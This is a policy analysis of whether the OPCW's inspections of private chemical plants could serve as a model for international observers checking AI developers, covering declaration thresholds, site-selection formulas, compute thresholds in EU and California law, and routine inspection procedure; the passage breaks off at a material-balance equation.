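# OPCW Industry Inspections as a Model for Observers in Private AI Companies

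## The Chemical Weapons Convention, AI developers and the argument from one to the other

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires member states to let international inspectors check that they comply. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. OPCW inspectors oversee the destruction of old weapons stocks and also visit commercial factories, whose owners have trade secrets to protect and may never have had anything to do with weapons. In recent years, several writers on AI policy have looked to the OPCW for ways a state could let outsiders check what its private AI companies are doing, as part of a promise to another state, without revealing what makes those companies valuable.

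### What the Convention bans and why it reaches private factories

Every state that has joined the Convention, called a State Party, agrees never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the ban applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, and even against an enemy who has used chemical weapons first.

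Under the Convention, whether a chemical is a weapon depends on its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Convention also has three lists of "scheduled" chemicals, ordered by the risk they pose and their use in legitimate industry. Inspectors use these lists to decide where to look, but the definition is not limited to listed chemicals, so the ban already covers a nerve agent that nobody has yet invented.

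A definition of this kind leads to inspections of commercial plants, because the same chemicals have both military and civilian uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics and pesticides. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. A plant that stores either chemical is almost certainly using it for peaceful purposes, but the chemical's presence does not prove that. If inspectors saw only military sites, a government that wanted weapons could have them made at a commercial plant.

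The drafters also had to decide when a state is responsible for something a company owns. They could not agree, for example, whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company it partly owns in another country. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that they solved this by tying the duty to places. A State Party is responsible for every relevant object in any place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns the object, and it may not help a corporation do what the state itself has promised not to do. Applied to AI, this rule would be useful because it would make a government responsible for a private data centre on its soil. It would be awkward to apply to a trained model, which is a file that a company can copy and keep in several countries at once.

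An inspection of a private plant involves four actors. The company reports its activities to the National Authority, the government office that collects declarations and deals with the OPCW. The State Party submits the declarations to the OPCW and must give it access to the site. The OPCW sends inspectors to check the declarations. The company has legal duties only to its own government, under that government's law. Most inspections are routine, which means that they imply no accusation and cover only sites above certain thresholds. The Convention also allows a State Party that suspects another of a violation to request a challenge inspection, which can send inspectors to any site at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI development, reports that no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

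### What an AI developer owns and what a state might promise

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main assets are the model weights (the numbers that a trained model consists of), the code that trains the models, the data they learn from, and research results, including the knowledge of which experiments failed. All of these assets are information, and anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector at a chemical plant cannot carry away a reactor. Smaller disclosures matter too; *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers often treat even a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, as highly sensitive intellectual property.

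A state could promise that such a company will not train models above a ceiling on computation, will not sell a model before it has passed certain tests, or will report serious accidents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for states to halt training runs above a set amount of computation, and mentions 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a figure that regulatory proposals have used for an initial ceiling. What observers need to see depends heavily on which promise they are checking. For a ceiling on computation, evidence about chips, electricity and usage logs might be enough. Checking a promise about testing brings observers much closer to the model itself, and so to the company's secrets.

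A state whose companies lead the field might accept observers so that a rival believes its promise of restraint. If the rival does not believe the promise, it keeps racing and the leader has slowed down for nothing, or the leader foresees this and never makes the promise. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that agreements might fail for this reason even between states that agree about the rules, but also thought that enough preparation would reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear arms control has coped with. Accepting observers makes sense for the leader only if the rival's restraint in return is worth more than whatever the observers might carry away, which is why the potential loss of trade secrets matters so much.

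### Four kinds of observer

"Observer" here means any outsider who enters an AI company's premises or systems to check a commitment. Whether a skeptical rival has reason to believe the findings depends largely on who appoints the observer.

| Who appoints the observer | Example | What a doubtful rival must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | The company's choice of evaluator and its terms of access |
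| A national regulator | Federal inspectors in American slaughterhouses | The government whose promise is in doubt |
| An international body | OPCW inspectors in chemical plants | The body's independence and skill |
| A rival state | American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory | Only that the agreed access is wide enough |

Company-appointed evaluators may be excellent, but they work under a contract with the firm they are checking. A national regulator has power over a private owner. American meat producers, for instance, may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites this rule as a precedent to argue for continuous supervision of AI chips. But a national regulator's power does little to reassure a foreign government, which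 will assume that the regulator reports what its own government wants reported.

The OPCW's staff are the third kind, treaty inspectors, whom an international body appoints under an agreement between states. An AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW would also send treaty inspectors.

Using observers from a rival state would go further than anything in the OPCW's industry inspections, but it has a precedent, even at a private company's plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). At Votkinsk the Americans watched every truck that left the gate. This worked because missiles are too large to hide, and the inspectors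 didn't need to learn much about how the factory made them. Model weights can leave a building by cable, so watching the gate would not catch them. Inspection between rivals is also fragile. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

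### Who has proposed the chemical model

Most proposals for an international AI inspectorate start from nuclear oversight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists several that would imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One is Robinson's 2025 plan for a United Nations agency, which calls for immediate talks between the United States and China so that a first version could exist by 2028. The chemical regime is usually mentioned as one of several models. Al Ramiah and colleagues name it as an inspiration alongside the nuclear regime and a set of export controls. Wasil and colleagues include it among five case studies and conclude from them that verification is essential but has to be weighed against the exposure of proprietary information and state secrets.

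Sofi (2026) makes a different complaint in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, which is that the OPCW has deep expertise in chemical weapons and issued a report in March 2026 on what AI means for the Convention, yet cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review. This is true, but the OPCW has no direct power over a chemical company in San Francisco either. The American government has that power and uses it because it has joined a treaty. AI lacks both the treaty obligation and the national law that would carry it out.

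The most developed version of the chemical proposal came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, and sorted the inspectors into three models: the parties inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation to do it, or the treaty uses inspectors from an existing organisation. Treaties between two states have the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for treaties among many states.

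The researchers see this as a strong precedent for an institutional inspectorate in any multilateral AI treaty. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, since slightly more than half of the multilateral treaties had no institutional inspectors, and counting what negotiators chose doesn't show whether it worked. The precedent also doesn't cover an agreement between the United States and China alone, which would be a two-party treaty. On this record, the natural arrangement for them would be the one used at Votkinsk and in Utah, with each side's inspectors on the other's soil. The chemical model becomes the obvious choice only once more states join, or if the two decide that a neutral inspector is easier to admit than an adversary's.

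The second finding, which shaped the proposal more, is that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties send to each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation that would follow the OPCW as an institution, "especially for industry participation", but take its technical design partly from the body that monitors for nuclear tests with a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories. Its first layer would be monitoring of power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. Inspectors would visit sites when that monitoring detected an anomaly or a state requested a visit, and would visit the most important facilities routinely. Certain anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states rarely dare to accuse a violator with a powerful patron.

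They also name three places where the comparison with arms control falters:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian use, they write, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.
- **Staff.** Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- **Speed.** The Convention's procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

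The first of these seems overstated. Industry inspectors deal with chemicals like phosgene, which have many civilian uses, and the test under the Convention is whether types and quantities fit a declared purpose. The real gap is the lack of an equivalent test for training runs. The point about pay is more serious than it looks, because the OPCW also limits its inspectors' tenure to seven years. An AI inspector on the same terms would leave with detailed knowledge of one developer's methods and a strong incentive to take a job with another. The researchers say little about trade secrets beyond the phrase about industry participation, and they set aside whether a treaty is politically achievable at all.

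*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify rules on AI hardware, classes physical inspection of data centres and chip factories as deployable now, with the strongest precedent of any method but a need for a lot of labour. The survey also cites a judgement by Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice visits and monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore visit sites today but might not catch a determined cheat. Both the survey and the draft treaty concentrate on hardware, and entering a developer's research operation is different and more intrusive.

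### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to anything close to this. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue and a channel for warnings. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, although the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses the usual term. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain.

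Even a warning channel requires some of the domestic institutions that the Convention relies on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. Such systems would perform a rudimentary form of a National Authority's work. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

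The agenda widened a little in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents then met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these accounts, which run to late November 2026,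 mentions inspection. The two presidents will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

There is, then, no commitment yet for observers to check. The chemical precedent bears on a question that would arise if one were made, and the case for relying on it runs in four steps:

1. International inspectors have long entered private chemical plants at a tolerable cost to trade secrets.
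2. Identifiable features of the regime explain why the cost has been tolerable.
3. AI companies have those features, or could be given them.
4. Observers could therefore enter AI companies at a tolerable cost.

The first step concerns only the harm that inspections might do to companies. Trade secrets would also stay safe if inspectors saw almost nothing, so evidence that nothing leaked has to be accompanied by evidence of what the inspectors learned.

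The second step of the argument depends on why the burden of inspection stayed low. The reason may be the regime's features: declared sites, routine visits that imply no accusation, legal protection for confidential information, agreed limits on what inspectors see, state power over private owners, and the industry's consent. Or the burden may have stayed low for another reason, for example because plants that make well-known bulk chemicals have few secrets to expose. In that case, copying these features would achieve much less.

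The Biological Weapons Convention is a reason for caution about the third step. It has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed the programme. Yet the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the treaty, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concern about proprietary information. The United States thus refused an arrangement similar to the one it accepts for its chemical plants. If AI companies are more like biotechnology firms, whose value lies in research, than like makers of bulk chemicals, the record of chemical inspections is the wrong one to generalise from.

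The fourth step does not quite follow from the other three. AI companies could have every feature that protects a chemical plant and still face a loss that no chemical plant faces. A competitor who obtains a leaked chemical process saves some years of development but must still build a factory, whereas leaked model weights are the finished product.

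## Which private sites must be declared and can be inspected

The OPCW carries out routine inspections only at sites that a government has declared, so the declaration rules determine which private owners can face them. For most kinds of plant, the Convention sets two thresholds based on yearly quantities. The State Party must declare a site that exceeds the lower threshold, and the OPCW may also inspect it if it exceeds the higher one. A site below both thresholds is not subject to routine inspection, but it can still face a challenge inspection.

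### Three schedules and a fourth group

In the treaty text published by the OPCW (1993), Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. A country may have at most one tonne of these in total at any time, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. It includes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can be converted into mustard gas in one reaction. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons or to make them but that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene and phosphorus trichloride.

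Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) form a fourth group. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a site belongs to this group if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", which are, roughly, identifiable carbon compounds. The threshold is 30 tonnes for any plant making a compound that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because these elements also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Equipment used to make a pesticide might also be used to make a chemical weapon, and UK government guidance (2016) explains that such plants matter because of their "versatile production capabilities".

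| Category | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) | Activity that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical use; any amount for protective use or at a state's single small-scale facility | Same as for declaration | Production |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing or consumption |
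| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes in total | Production |
| OCPF, ordinary | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | Production by synthesis |
| OCPF, compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Production by synthesis |

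Owners whose sites fall between the declaration and inspection thresholds must report but receive no routine visits under that category. The gap is widest in Schedule 2, where the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold, and it disappears for ordinary OCPFs. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites, only 229 of them inspectable. Across all categories there were 5,502 declarable sites and 5,072 inspectable ones, in 80 countries. OCPFs made up 4,441 of the inspectable sites, or almost nine in ten, so most private plants on the inspectable list are open to inspection because of what their equipment might be used for.

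Governments also disclose less about lower-risk sites. For a Schedule 2 plant, they give exact tonnages, production capacity and the chemical's uses. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. For an ordinary OCPF, they name the site, its owner, its main activities and the approximate number of plants on it, and choose one of three broad ranges for output. A rival who read an OCPF declaration would learn very little about the business. An AI treaty could likewise require a range for computation instead of an exact figure.

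Governments must declare planned Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 activity at least 60 days before the year begins, and any later addition at least five days before it starts. OCPF lists cover the previous year. Advance declarations would matter more for AI, because a developer could start and finish a training run long before an annual list of past activity was due.

All of this depends on governments filing accurate forms on time, and many do not. In 2024, the OPCW received declarations of past activities from 102 states, 76 of which met the deadline. The forms covering 2023 included 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between member states that were large enough to need declaring. Of these, 567 had discrepancies, which typically arise when the exporter and the importer report different figures. That is a high rate for a regime that is more than 25 years old and covers goods customs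 officers can weigh. The mismatches came to light only because two governments report each transfer, and cross-border sales of AI chips could be checked the same way.

### Two plants, two outcomes

Suppose a company makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at one plant. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor, so the plant exceeds both the 1-tonne threshold above which its government must declare it and the 10-tonne threshold above which the OPCW can inspect it. The same rules would cover a printing-ink company that bought and used 12 tonnes, because consumption counts too. The thresholds apply to each of the previous three calendar years and the coming one, so a single year at 12 tonnes keeps a site open to inspection for three more years, even if production stops.

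Now suppose that another company makes 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 precursor. Its government must declare the plant because it makes more than 30 tonnes. The plant is not subject to routine inspection unless it makes more than 200 tonnes, even though it produces more than twelve times the tonnage of the first one. This assumes that the site makes no other Schedule 3 chemical in declarable amounts. If it also made 60 tonnes of phosgene, the total would be 210 tonnes and the site would become inspectable. It could also qualify as an OCPF through its other products. A company that only bought and used phosphorus trichloride would not have to appear in any plant declaration, because Schedule 3 counts only production.

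The second plant still poses a risk, because phosphorus trichloride is on the schedules for its role in making weapons, and 150 tonnes is a lot of it. The drafters accepted the gap because the chemical has ordinary commercial uses, and lower thresholds would have covered more plants than the risk seemed to justify. The thresholds are therefore a compromise between danger and burden, and an AI threshold would have to be one too.

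### How the OPCW chooses among inspectable sites

The OPCW leaves less of its choice of sites to chance in riskier categories. It inspects Schedule 1 facilities systematically and keeps monitoring instruments on site. It makes an initial visit to every inspectable Schedule 2 site, normally within a year of the site's first declaration. It then decides how often to return based on factors such as the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts stored and how easily the plant could switch to making a weapon. It must keep the exact date unpredictable and may not visit the same site more than twice a year.

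For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, a computer draws the sites at random with weights. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) describes how the OCPF draw works. Each site receives a relevance score, called A15:

A15 = N<sup>1.5</sup> × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M is 3 for a site making between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 for any other. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes a compound with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 if none does. A is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if there has been no inspection within the last ten years.

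A site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes of output, a high-risk product group and a phosphorus compound would score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A single plant making 50,000 tonnes of an ordinary solvent would score 1. The formula gives the largest producers no extra weight for their tonnage, presumably because a plant built to make one commodity continuously is hard to convert to other uses.

The OPCW then divides each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score. It draws 85% of first-time inspections from the top third, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom, so that no owner can count on avoiding inspection. A site's chance of selection within each pool depends half on its score and half on geography. A country's geographical weight is one plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool. A country with 100 sites therefore has a weight of 6 and a country with 4 sites has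 a weight of 2, so on geography alone each site in the smaller country is about eight times as likely to be selected.

A yearly cap also limits visits to Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in any one country to three plus 5% of its declared sites in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 such sites can receive 5 visits. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites, and each additional site lowers the share that inspectors can visit. According to figures in NACWC's *Verification*, a summary by the Indian National Authority, India reached the maximum in 2014 and 2017. Its total number of inspections was higher in both years because the cap does not cover Schedules 1 and 2.

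The budget limits coverage even more. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and reached 18% of inspectable Schedule 2 sites, but only 3% each of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. At 137 OCPF inspections a year, inspecting each of the 4,441 sites once would take about 32 years. The OPCW (2025) has approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the number it carried out each year before the pandemic.

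The OPCW has also had more trouble choosing which of these plants to inspect than it has had with any other kind. Gulay and Forman (2015) recount in *Data Analytics and the CWC* that the OPCW at first drew a country at random, with an equal chance for each, and then picked a plant site within it. It changed the method for 2008 and again for 2012, after member states asked for inspections at more relevant sites. The diplomats who led the talks wanted better targeting without asking governments for more information, so the OPCW had to rely on the same forms, which contained little detail, and revised the product weights using what its inspectors had found at earlier sites.

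Even that method was supposed to be temporary. The Convention says that proposals by member states should also influence the draw, but the states have not agreed how. In the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the Director-General was still reporting on the interim method more than eleven years after the OPCW introduced it. Bad forms also waste visits. In 2024 inspectors travelled to three OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable.

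### What an AI declaration would list

A chemical declaration names the owner, the site, the plant and, for scheduled chemicals, the substance and its purpose. An AI declaration could likewise name a company, the data centre it uses, the training run and the resulting model. The hard choice is which of these four the declaration threshold should apply to, since crossing it would bring the other three into the system.

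A data centre is the closest thing to a chemical plant because it has an address, draws a measurable amount of power and is hard to move. But a large data centre is also versatile, like an OCPF. It may train a frontier model one month and serve videos or weather forecasts the next, and an inspector cannot tell which from the number of chips. Developers also rent computing power from other companies, so the owner of the building may not know what its tenant is doing.

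Training runs are closer to the activity that a treaty would restrain. Engineers measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, and existing laws already use that measure. But a run is not tied to one site. A developer can pause it, divide it between buildings or countries, or continue training an older model. A treaty would need a rule for adding the pieces together, as the Convention does when it adds up a site's Schedule 3 chemicals.

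If the worry is that a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, declaring models above a capability threshold would address the danger most directly. But nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a state that had promised never to build such a model would learn that it had broken its promise only after building one.

Whole companies are the easiest to list, because there are few frontier developers and revenue or research spending would identify most of them. A list of companies would also cover research that isn't part of any single large training run. But it would not specify what inspectors should check once they arrive, and a new firm or a government laboratory could do the same work without meeting the revenue or spending threshold.

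Two laws now use compute thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue against this classification, and the Commission may also apply it to a model below the threshold.

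California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

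Neither law has a second threshold like the Convention's, above which sites are open to routine outside inspection. The two figures could supply one, with declaration at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and inspection at 10<sup>26</sup>. That would reproduce the tenfold gap in Schedule 2. Smaller developers would report, and the largest would also admit inspectors. The selection rules would need more adjustment. Under the OPCW's cap, a country with 20 declared AI sites would receive at most four visits a year, and a lottery makes little sense for so small a group. The Schedule 2 approach, in which every site gets a first visit and later visits depend on risk, would suit frontier developers better.

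### Why a compute threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding better ways to train, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a result that needs C operations today will need C / r<sup>t</sup> after t years. If r is 3, a result that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>26</sup> / 9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years.

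Threefold a year is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the improvement was about fourfold a year. The table applies the same calculation to each of these rates.

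| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.4 years |

At Amodei's rate, a model just large enough to need declaring in California today could be matched in two years by one that falls below even the European line. On the slowest estimate, this would take almost four years, which is still short for a treaty. These estimates concern general performance at predicting text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly. They also leave out other ways to improve a model that stays below the line, such as training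 it on a larger model's answers or letting it use more computation on each question after training.

Chemistry fixes the amount of mustard gas that a tonne of thiodiglycol can yield, and the amount that injures a person has not changed since 1917. The 10-tonne threshold would become outdated as quickly as a compute threshold only if chemists found a way, within two years, to get the same quantity of mustard gas from 1.1 tonnes. This is impossible, so the Convention's quantities have been able to stand since 1993. New manufacturing methods can make a plant easier to hide, but they do not make the old figure meaningless.

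Whether the erosion matters depends on what the agreement is meant to do. If two states want to restrain only whoever is at the frontier, a fixed line may last for some years, since the largest runs have kept growing. If they want to keep a particular capability out of reach, the line has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. If that compute falls threefold each year, a line that began at 10<sup>26</sup> would stand at about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> after five years. Far more organisations can afford a run of that size. Like the OPCW with OCPFs, the inspectorate would then have a long list of versatile sites, most of them harmless, and few good grounds for choosing among them. It would also have to agree on the rate, since a fourfold annual fall would put the line about four times lower after five years than a threefold one.

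### When the danger is a matter of judgement

A sceptic could accept all these adjustments and still think the comparison fails, because the OPCW's routine inspections cause little dispute by sticking to facts, while AI inspections would turn into arguments. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains sarin. But whether a model is judged dangerously good at designing pathogens depends on which tests the evaluators choose, how hard they work to draw out its abilities and how much help they think a malicious user would need. A government that disliked the verdict could always find an expert to dispute it.

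But the Convention faced much the same difficulty, because it defines a weapon by its purpose, which is as much a matter of judgement as capability is. The drafters put that judgement into the prohibition and kept it out of routine inspections, in which inspectors at a private plant compare quantities with a declaration and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise ban dangerous systems but base declarations on the number of chips or operations. The AI Act already has this structure, because its legal test is capability, and the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

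Even in chemistry, counting leaves some disputes unresolved. Governments need special guidelines for mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical, and these depend partly on how easily someone could recover the chemical. The OCPF rules count only production "by synthesis", and in 2024 the OPCW was still holding consultations on "bio-mediated processes", in which organisms or enzymes help to make the product. Disputes over what belongs to a single training run would be similar, and negotiators could probably settle most of them.

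I think the reply succeeds against the objection as stated. A countable trigger also protects trade secrets better, because an inspector who is adding up operations has less need to see the model than one who is testing what it can do. But someone will still have to decide when the number no longer tracks the danger, and that requires a judgement about capabilities. The Convention's members have rarely had to make such a decision. They first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, after attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. On the estimates above, the parties to an AI treaty would have to revisit their threshold every year or two, and each revision would determine which of their own companies had to accept inspections.

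## What happens during a routine inspection

Suppose the plant making 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is in Britain, and the OPCW has decided to inspect it. The owner will receive a team of international inspectors, escorted by a team of British officials. The inspectors can stay for up to four days, and their final report usually follows about two weeks after they return to The Hague.

### Notice, objections and arrival

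An inspection begins when the OPCW's Director-General sends a message to the British government, which must acknowledge it within an hour. The message identifies the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors and their time of arrival. The government then telephones the company. Under the Schedule 2 rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice and may inspect for at most 96 hours. For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the UK National Authority's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives limits of at least 120 hours' notice and at most 24 hours on site.

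| | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length of inspection | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Records that inspectors check in Britain | Last three calendar years and the current year so far | Last calendar year and the current year so far | Last calendar year and the current year so far |
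| Average inspector days per inspection, 2024 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

The averages in the last row come from dividing the totals in the OPCW's report on 2024. The time limits exclude the opening briefing and up to 24 hours at the end for writing up the findings, and the inspectors and the host government can agree to an extension. Riskier sites get less warning and longer visits. At a Schedule 1 facility, the notice can be as short as 24 hours before the inspectors enter the country, and the visit has no time limit.

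The British government will have had the chance to object to inspectors long before the message arrives. Under the general rules of verification on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW sends every State Party a list of proposed inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A state has 30 days to reject any of them, without giving a reason, and those it rejects cannot take part in inspections on its territory. It can also object later to someone it accepted, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team, so it cannot use an objection to delay the visit. If objections leave the OPCW with too few inspectors for a country, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council, a governing body made up of member states.

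Under the treaty, only the state can object to an inspector, not the company. In an AI agreement, the American and Chinese governments would probably each reject the other's nationals, and each would worry about inspectors who had once worked for a foreign competitor. The OPCW can cope with refusals because there are plenty of chemical engineers. Far fewer people can make sense of a frontier developer's training records, and many of them have worked for one of its rivals. An AI inspectorate with the same rule could quickly run short of staff, so the parties might have to limit the number of refusals.

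The inspectors land at a government-designated airport and must be able to reach the plant within 12 hours. The leader of the British escorts opens the inspection mandate, which the Chemical Weapons Convention defines as the Director-General's instructions to the team for that inspection. The escorts check the mandate's signature, the inspectors' United Nations passports and their equipment, which travels in sealed bags. They can refuse any device that doesn't match the OPCW's approved list. But they cannot search the inspectors' papers, which have the same protection as a diplomat's, and the inspectors may communicate in code with OPCW headquarters in The Hague.

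A team usually has two to four inspectors. In Britain, two officials from the energy department and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down usually escort them. The escorts help the company protect its confidential information and make sure the inspectors get what they are entitled to. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads the escorts and first asks the company whether it consents to the visit.

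### Inside the plant

At the plant, a company representative briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, though the UK National Authority says one hour is usually enough. The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant's manufacturing processes, which companies do not have to declare. Much of what they first learn is therefore what the company chooses to present. They may then tour the site. Afterwards, they give the escorts and the company an inspection plan, which all three discuss and agree on.

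During the physical inspection, inspectors follow the chemical's path through the plant. They look at where the raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the lines to storage, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They may also ask to see laboratories, warehouses, disused plants, first-aid rooms and the fire station.

Inspectors take an interest in first-aid rooms and fire stations because they want to confirm that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Anyone making nerve agent would need unusual precautions, so inspectors look for signs of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists many such signs, including decontamination equipment, blast protection, armed guards, sealed control rooms, unusual construction materials and medical staff ready to treat exposure to a weapon.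 American plants often have some of these for ordinary reasons, and the Bureau advises owners to explain them. But a secret weapons line would be hard to run safely without several of them, and most cannot be removed in two days.

At the thiodiglycol plant, the inspectors also have to establish that the company declared the right quantities and has not diverted any of the chemical to weapons. They do both by means of a material balance:

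opening stock + production = transfers + closing stock

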